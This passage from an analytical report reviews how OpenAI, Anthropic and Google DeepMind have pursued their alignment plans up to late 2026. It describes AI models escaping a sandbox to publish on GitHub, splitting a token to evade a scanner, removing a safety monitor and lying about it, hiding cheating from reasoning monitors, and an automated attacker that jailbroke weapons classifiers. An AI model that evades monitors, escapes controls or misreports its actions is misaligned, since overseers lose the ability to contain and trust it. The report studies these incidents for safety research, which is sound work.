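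Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. Six days is also much less time than the original authors spent, although an agent that stops early with money left would probably not have used more time well. Several members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool to check whether the choice of model or software explained the failure. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

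The result is evidence against calling either OpenAI's intern or the system in Anthropic's August study a roughly human-level alignment researcher, because that job includes deciding which experiments are worth running. It is consistent with OpenAI's claim about its intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction. It is also consistent with Anthropic's study, since the same model can be very good at raising a score and poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

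Experts could recognise bad answers to the questions in this test, but Leike's plan would eventually need automated researchers to work on questions where experts could not. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out such problems, naming scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous there, because people would misjudge the work and miss errors. They also note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

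The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects AI research to progress as mathematics has, where models went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems within a few years. He sees both as fields where persistence and wide knowledge uncover many easy gains. That is a good reason to expect fast progress on alignment problems whose solutions can be tested. The comparison is weaker for problems without a test, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

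Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers and with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not include Fable 5 in their first attempt because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

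## What has OpenAI planned since it closed the team?

Altman and Brockman answered Leike on 18 May 2024, the day after he explained his resignation. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the departures had pushed OpenAI's leaders to reaffirm their commitment to safety. The two wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help guide it. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interprets this as a preference for working on safety while developing a real product, rather than trying to anticipate a superintelligence that might appear later. Altman and Brockman did not set a new target to replace the four-year goal.

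### The case for learning from current models

OpenAI explained this choice more fully in its principles of March 2025. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case developers could only practise for that moment, and treat weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2. By 2025 OpenAI saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers can best prepare for the next model by learning from the current one, and releasing it helps reveal misuse and gives society time to adapt.

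This approach has an important advantage over the superalignment team's, which had to use substitutes for systems that didn't exist yet. Real use produces failures that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In an internal test, it found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and published its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up after failing to find a hole.

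OpenAI's tests had not covered this kind of persistence. The company noticed the problem because only some employees had access and it was monitoring them. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and then restored limited use. A theorist could have predicted that persistent models would push against their limits, but probably could not have written those tests without seeing the incident.

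The approach works only while developers can see the failures and tolerate the consequences. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other people had already copied the technique, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was a training trick, but a leaked password or malicious code would be just as hard to take back. OpenAI partly accepted this point in 2025, when it wrote that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits. It might then limit a model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

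Critics of the 2025 principles welcomed their publication more than their content. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, objected to both the strategy and the way OpenAI communicated it. The assumption that matters most for the 2023 plan is continuous progress. Dangerous behaviour can appear abruptly even when capability rises smoothly. By OpenAI's account, its earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of the sandbox, while the new one escaped in an hour.

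### What the later documents commit OpenAI to

In its 2025 principles, OpenAI proposed several layers of defence, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed, and said it would favour safety methods that improve as models do. It kept its central idea from 2023, that more capable AI could help align superintelligence, but called this "not yet proven".

Altman and Pachocki presented a safety approach alongside the research targets of October 2025, but unlike the targets, it had no dates. The approach had five layers: what a model fundamentally values, whether it pursues a task as its user intended, whether it behaves reliably, whether it withstands attempts to trick it, and what the surrounding system lets it do.

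By July 2026 OpenAI was mostly reporting work it had already done. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It had also built a monitor that follows a whole run and had given users better ways to inspect what a model had done. It promised to keep narrowing the gap between its tests and real use.

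The most demanding proposal came on 28 September, shortly after OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models over a sandbox escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For a training run, the developer might claim that the model cannot do harm outside its sandbox. The developer would then need evidence that the sandbox can contain a model that capable, and that a monitor would notice an escape attempt in time for someone to stop it. A reviewer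 can challenge each piece of evidence separately, which is much harder with a general assurance that the run is safe.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the detailed guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should clean training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn a reward, and set thresholds that block progress if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model still in training. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit later, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a run and calls a person on duty. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passes still needs separate checks before employees or customers use it.

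OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried all of it out. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

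| Document | What OpenAI undertook to do, or said it was doing | By when | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, March 2025 | Make sure people can intervene in autonomous systems and switch them off | No date | Which systems this covers, and tests of the controls |
| Safety approach, October 2025 | Protect models through five layers | No date | A measure for each layer |
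| Long-running models, July 2026 | Monitor whole runs; pause or roll back when needed | In place for one internal model | How often the monitor misses something |
| Safety-case guidelines, September 2026 | Write a framework for safety documentation in frontier training | No date | The framework and the documentation |
| Account of safeguards, November 2026 | Review safety at each stage; train frontier models without live internet access; monitor all internal use with tools | In force, by OpenAI's account | Access to OpenAI's systems or an independent report |

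No one can check these commitments from public evidence, either because OpenAI gave no measure or because only the company can see whether it follows them. The later ones are still an improvement on the 2025 principles. For example, "no live internet access" is a clear condition that an outside assessor with the right access could confirm in an afternoon.

### How the company came to rely on written reasoning

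OpenAI's newer models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI now uses this monitoring for much of the checking that its 2023 plan had assigned to interpretability. The method is practical because researchers can interpret only part of a large model's internal activity, but they can easily understand a sentence in which the model proposes to cheat.

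One of the July incidents shows why it helps to monitor a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the computer that ran the evaluation, but a scanner blocked the command because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program was running, so that the whole token never passed through the scanner. A filter that checks one action at a time might have allowed every one of these steps, but the model had written, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

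OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session like this and ask the user to look. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop in that computing environment, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The replay is a rough test because, as OpenAI acknowledged, a model does not always misbehave the same way twice. The company reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it had restored access.

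#### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The monitor is useful only if models keep writing down what they intend, so OpenAI's September guidelines say that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see its reasoning. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 8 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning lowers the score for those 8. The model can raise its score by cheating less or by not admitting it, and the grader rewards both equally. After more training, it might cheat on 6 tasks and admit it on 1. The monitor's count would fall from 8 to 1 while the number of tasks it cheats on fell only from 10 to 6, and the model would be hiding most of its cheating.

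OpenAI researchers reported such an effect in March 2025. When they trained a model under strong pressure not to write down plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating at a high rate. The rule therefore gives up some useful training signal to keep the monitor working, but it can't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, because training on a model's final answers also changes how it reasons. In October 2025, Altman described the readable chain of thought as an exciting but somewhat fragile tool.

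OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was harder to monitor than earlier models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said in November that models generally become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI now measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. It uses the term for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the score fell, the company would at least know that its main check was weakening.

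#### Another 20%

Monitoring also requires extra computing power, which OpenAI put in August 2026 at roughly 20% of inference compute, the computing power used to run models after training. If running the monitored models takes 100 units of compute a year, monitoring adds about 20, or a sixth of the total of 120. The July 2023 promise was for a share of a fixed stock of chips, whereas the compute used for monitoring rises and falls with use of the models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

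Spending on monitoring the reasoning of current models can prevent accidents now and supply examples for research, but it doesn't by itself produce a method for aligning a much stronger system. If OpenAI counts monitoring towards the old pledge, as Kwon's 2024 letter would allow, growing use of its products could be enough to meet it without any extra work on superintelligence.

### Does monitoring treat only the symptoms?

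A monitor that stops a model from stealing a password doesn't remove whatever led the model to try. Critics of this approach expect developers to find a failure, write a test for it, train until the model passes, and then find a new failure that the test didn't cover. In the worst case, the training teaches the model which kinds of misbehaviour people notice. Leike had raised the same problem about RLHF in 2023.

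Layers of defence help less than they seem to if one skill defeats several of them. Suppose a model breaks out of its sandbox in 1 of 100 attempts and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, the model escapes unnoticed once in 2,000 attempts. But a model that understands the company's systems well enough to break out may also know what the monitor detects. If the monitor misses half of those escapes, the model escapes unnoticed once in 200 attempts. The incident with the divided token is a mild example, since the model worked out what the scanner could not detect. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

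OpenAI says it trains its models for alignment and also uses monitoring and sandboxes, because it can't yet rely on that training alone. In November it said this about the research stage, and added that the balance shifts towards alignment and controls on the wider system as a model gets broader access. It also has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Some of its fixes address the causes of unsafe behaviour. For example, training a model to remember its instructions removes one reason for disobeying them. OpenAI also found that improving results on tests drawn from real incidents made models behave more safely in later use.

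That is a reasonable defence of monitoring as a temporary measure, and no developer has a proven alternative, but it is less convincing as a plan for superintelligence. A fix for a model that forgets an instruction is little evidence of how to handle one that remembers the instruction and chooses to ignore it. The 2023 plan was meant for systems whose work people could no longer check, while OpenAI's current safeguards assume that someone still can. Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty in September, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

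### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a common measure of progress. He wants developers to use it and other measurements to agree on limits they will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, so he evidently doesn't expect the present method to last.

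Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model gives the correct token a 50% probability in one place and 20% in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 1.15. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. OpenAI's published figures come from code in its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The last column below converts each score into the geometric average probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

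| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki associates them with large jumps in ability. He acknowledged several weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different training data and test sets, a score doesn't translate directly into ability at any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Chain-of-thought reasoning also makes models more capable without lowering perplexity.

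The last weakness is a serious problem if the scores are used to limit AI development. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, they could have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. thezvi still wants other companies to publish their scores, because the scores would show how fast each company is progressing even if they can't be compared between companies. Microsoft has done so, using OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. The Greek news site Infocom cites TechCrunch's caution that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from the company's private code. Infocom also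 reports that Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty of comparing laboratories.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a proposal for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

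The 2023 plan treated alignment as the problem to solve before superintelligence arrived. Altman and Brockman now argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They think society should decide how far AI should exceed people. They also say that shared rules are needed because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and they cite OpenAI's own pause in September as a decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

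The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI conceded that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment" (Mint, *People must remain in control of future*), and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The promise never to build an uncontrollable superintelligence is impossible to check in this form. OpenAI could make it checkable, without waiting for its competitors, by publishing a perplexity score and the monitoring result it would need before going past that score.

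## What did Anthropic plan, and what has it carried out?

In its first plan, *Core views* (March 2023), Anthropic took seriously the possibility that nobody would ever be able to control a superintelligence. The company did not know how hard alignment would be, so it described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
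| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with AI's effects on jobs and power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent catastrophe, and sound the alarm so that institutions can stop dangerous AI |

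In a "near-pessimistic" case, Anthropic might instead press for a halt in AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

The scenarios are hard to tell apart, because a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. If a model passes every honesty test its developers can devise, either training has made it honest or it has learned to recognise tests and act honest during them. Anthropic thought these two cases would be very difficult to distinguish with interpretability and nearly impossible to distinguish with other methods, and for that reason it called interpretability a "big, risky bet".

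Anthropic divided its safety research into methods for training better-behaved models and ways of evaluating whether those methods work. If alignment is easy, the training methods matter most. If it is hard, the evaluation research has to find the flaws in those methods. If it is impossible, the evaluation research supplies the evidence for stopping AI development.

Much of the portfolio resembled OpenAI's later plan, including scalable oversight, generalisation and deliberately training deception into small models. It also included process-oriented learning, which OpenAI's plan lacked. Suppose a model manages a client's savings. If training rewards profit, the model can score well by misleading the client. If an expert instead has to understand and approve each step, the model gains nothing from a trick the expert can't follow. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train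 safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. None of the goals in its 2026 roadmap mentions it, and outsiders cannot check how far the work went because the 2023 essay set no measure for it.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described what he thought the company still needed. This was his own view, and he stressed that it did not commit Anthropic to anything. He wanted developers to have largely solved alignment for the first systems able to do most remote jobs. Those systems could then take on much of the remaining safety research. This is close to the plan Leike led at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. Anthropic has since tried parts of that plan in its studies of automated alignment research.

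### Has Anthropic acted as if alignment might be impossible?

*Core views* contained two near-term promises, and both count as kept. In September 2023, Anthropic published the safety commitments it had mentioned, though in 2026 it withdrew the pledge to pause that was among them. It has also let outside bodies such as METR and UK AISI test its models.

Anthropic's larger promise was to keep acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was enough evidence against it. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, or what result would make it sound the alarm. No one can check from public evidence whether Anthropic has kept this promise.

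By 2026 some of Anthropic's staff were clearly not assuming a good outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, wrote in a post that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Davis quotes him in a trade magazine column, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Her title comes from Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, published in October, which lists that sentence as the first of five outcomes the company uses to measure its progress (Anthropic, 2026). The sentence describes a goal, and Hubinger, who is working on it, thinks it is still far off.

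Critics say that Anthropic's conduct does not fit its warnings. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Core views* obliged the company to act as if it might be in a pessimistic world. The post also claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released models that advanced the frontier, including Claude 3 Opus. *Core views* did not promise to stay behind competitors. It said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released a version once the gap with competitors had narrowed, and it argued that serious safety research requires frontier models. It does not show what leaders told investors in private.

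The essay's main weakness is that it hardly discusses what would keep Anthropic to its intentions. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company claiming it would resist those incentives should justify the claim at length. He also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

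Amodei addressed a version of this criticism in autumn 2026. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated fears, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Both lists are consistent with the 2023 plan, because it called for building powerful models and warning about them.

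### What would the 2027 interpretability target require?

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the ideal to a brain scan. A developer would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, ways of tricking it and other weaknesses, train it further to correct them, and then scan it again to see whether the training had worked.

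As of the beginning of December 2026, the target is not yet due, whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. Either the 2027 goal is less demanding than this, or the company chose a date earlier than its chief executive's own forecast.

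The goal's wording also leaves "reliably" and "most" undefined. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 tendencies in a model, of which 20 are real problems. A scan that detects 80% of the problems finds 16. If it also flags 5% of the 980 harmless tendencies, it raises 49 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its 65 alarms are real. It is unclear whether that counts as reliable. The scan finds most of the problems, but that would be little comfort if one of the four it missed were a plan to deceive the model's developers. Researchers can also calculate the 80% only if they already know about all 20 problems, which in practice means planting them.

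Anthropic had tried a small version of this test. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. According to Amodei, more than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the investigators knew there was something to find, whereas a developer examining a new model has to decide whether there is a problem at all and when to stop looking.

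A complete scan was also a long way off. Anthropic had found about 30 million features, patterns of activity that stand for recognisable ideas, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3% of them. Researchers had just begun to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

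### What have researchers found by looking inside models?

By the time Amodei wrote, researchers were already finding the features less reliable than they had seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, describes the disappointment of 2024 and 2025. Teams mapping the same model got different maps. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked at least as well as the maps.

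The simplest of these is the linear probe. An example in Astral Codex Ten uses a model with only three neurons. A researcher gives it texts about cats, averages each neuron's activity and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check a new text, she multiplies its three activity values by those averages and adds the results. A text that produces 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.62, while a text about chairs that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05 scores about 0.10. Researchers have to think of a problem before they can build a probe for it. A probe for deception works the same way as the cat probe, but someone first has to supply examples of the model deceiving people. The probe can then find similar cases, but it may miss a kind of deception that looks different inside the model.

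Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts, but had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

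One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of its thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A monitor that reads only text would miss this unwritten reasoning, so the team wants to improve and deploy monitors that read the model's internal activity. Another reason is that Claude has misbehaved outside the laboratory, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. The team has put a lot of work into finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

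Investigating incidents is useful, and may be the best practical evidence so far that interpretability helps. But investigators start from an action they already know about, while the 2027 target requires finding the tendency beforehand. Lindsey's priorities suggest that Anthropic is still working on both finding problems in advance and catching them as they happen.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also suggests that the company lacks a reliable scan for misalignment, since it could rely on such a scan much more heavily than on any one line of evidence in the report. Anthropic argues there that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown to it. It draws on its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the actual training and the results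 of its alignment assessment. From each of these alone, it judges such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining partial evidence is sensible as long as the four lines don't share a blind spot.

The report's limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. The second is a problem for interpretability as well as for ordinary testing, because researchers can read a model's activity only while it is processing something. If a flaw appears in one situation out of 10,000, an audit of 2,000 randomly chosen situations has about an 82% chance of missing it. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

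Anthropic has done the interpretability work it said it would do, and it uses the results to assess its models. This evidence doesn't show that any method detects most problems, and the team has moved away from the full map that would have come closest to a brain scan. In November, Amodei still named how well developers can look inside a model as one of the things that decide whether people lose control of it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

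### What did the Frontier Safety Roadmap promise?

The roadmap that came with version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave most of its goals much nearer dates and narrower wording. Anthropic set the first goals on 19 February 2026 and keeps their original text in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets it has completed, changed or retired. Many entries also record how confident the company was, which helps readers tell ambitious targets from routine ones. For example, it was "highly confident" that it could write an internal report on data retention, but only moderately confident about beating its outside testers.

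The table shows the status of each goal at the start of December 2026. The alignment goal has four rows because it contained four separate undertakings.

| Goal | Due | What Anthropic reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way, announced on 2 April | Kept |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data, then set a new goal or say it would not | 1 April, then six weeks | Finished the report on 29 March; said on 5 May that it would set no new goal | Kept |
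| Inventory and cost estimate for research under extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September | Inventory and test environments done; little work on physical security | May date redefined; September date partly kept |
| Prototype that ties a model's answers to one set of weights | 30 September | Working on live traffic | Kept |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July | Published the Advanced AI Framework in June | Kept |
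| Keep the public copy of Claude's constitution up to date | 1 October | Up to date, under a rule changed in July | Redefined |
| Check a sample of training data against the constitution | 1 October | Done, then stopped as a routine | Kept |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | 1 October | Evidence from it in all recent system cards | Kept |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned | 1 October | Done less extensively than intended | Partly kept |
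| Beat outside testers at finding ways past its weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | Kept |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | In progress | Not yet due |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | In progress | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | In progress | Not yet due |
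| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | In progress | Not yet due |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Not yet due |

Nearly all these verdicts rely on Anthropic's own account, except those on the policy proposals and the constitution, which anyone can read. Anthropic has reported some of its own failures, as in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. That makes its reports more believable, but outsiders still can't inspect its internal prototypes.

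The goal on outside testers produced the most detailed result. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay people to find jailbreaks that get past the classifiers screening Claude's conversations for help with weapons. It built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic has promised a fuller account.

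The prototype for tracing answers to a model meets its target. Anthropic now calls the technique "inference verification" instead of "provable inference", because it thinks it can also get enough assurance in other ways. Outsiders would need the technical details to judge whether the prototype offers proof in the strict sense.

The policy goal counts as kept, with a reservation. Anthropic originally promised proposals for managing AI risk "globally", but Anthropic (2026) wrote its Advanced AI Framework mainly for the US federal government, while adding that many of the principles apply more widely. When it announced a donation to Public First Action, Anthropic summarised the framework as asking that governments be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that behave unsafely and ultimately slow or block dangerous models. Calvin argues that a draft bill the company shared with Congress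 departs from this by overriding significant parts of state law and setting a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. thezvi found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. The roadmap goal required only that Anthropic publish its proposals, so the dispute over its lobbying does not affect whether the goal was kept.

Some of the remaining goals are easy to meet. For example, Anthropic can meet its goal for the framework on pace, due in January, by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided not to.

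#### The alignment goal

"Upholding Claude's Constitution" was the only goal under the roadmap's alignment heading. In February, Anthropic committed to updating the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it changed the start of the 90 days to when it deploys a model trained on the new version, and described this as a clarification. For example, if staff revised the constitution on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the old wording would require publication by 30 May and the new wording by 30 August. There is a good argument for the new rule, since the constitution affects the public only through models that people or staff use. But the change came almost five months after Anthropic set the goal and allows more time, so this part of the goal counts as redefined.

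The shortfall on testing matters more. Anthropic had planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether its assessments caught them. OpenAI had made such tests the last step of its 2023 plan. In October, Anthropic reported that it had done some of this and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had said in February that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough, so it knew about this weakness when it set the goal.

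Anthropic then retired the whole goal on 19 October while it considered which targets would be most useful for alignment. It kept only the commitment to update the public constitution. Its alignment assessments continue, but at the beginning of December the roadmap had no dated goals for alignment, though it had them for security, safeguards and policy. The company has promised to publish more of its thinking but has not said when.

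### Are public goals better than commitments?

Anthropic's defenders think the roadmap is more honest than what it replaced. Holden Karnofsky, who argued inside the company for the new policy, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers goals that a company openly describes as aspirations. GovAI agreed that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

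Critics replied that people had relied on the old promises. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but said it had still broken its word in ways that would make future trust and coordination harder. He did not object in principle to having both hard commitments and softer targets. On the evidence so far, the targets have been useful. Through them, outsiders learned of one postponed deadline, one redefined rule and two shortfalls, on physical security and on testing the alignment arguments, that they probably would not have heard about otherwise, though the targets could not prevent Anthropic from removing one of them.

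Anthropic also expected to have met most of the roadmap's goals by the time AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met a related threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain.

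Anthropic had named five groups of goals that it expected to have mostly finished by the time AI could do this. In November it had reported completing two of them, the long-range security projects and the policy proposals. In a third, it had built the automated attacker but not the system for investigating attacks. The fourth, monitoring of internal AI development, was due on 1 January. The fifth was the consistent use of alignment audits, but three weeks before the filing Anthropic had retired the goal that covered them.

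## What have Google DeepMind and the other developers published?

Google DeepMind published its plan in April 2025, later than OpenAI and Anthropic and at much greater length. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) spend more than 100 pages on how to keep AI from causing "severe harm", which they define as incidents serious enough to harm humanity significantly. Their plan is for AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks that superintelligence might bring to later research, so their target is nearer than OpenAI's 2023 target.

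### What the approach assumes

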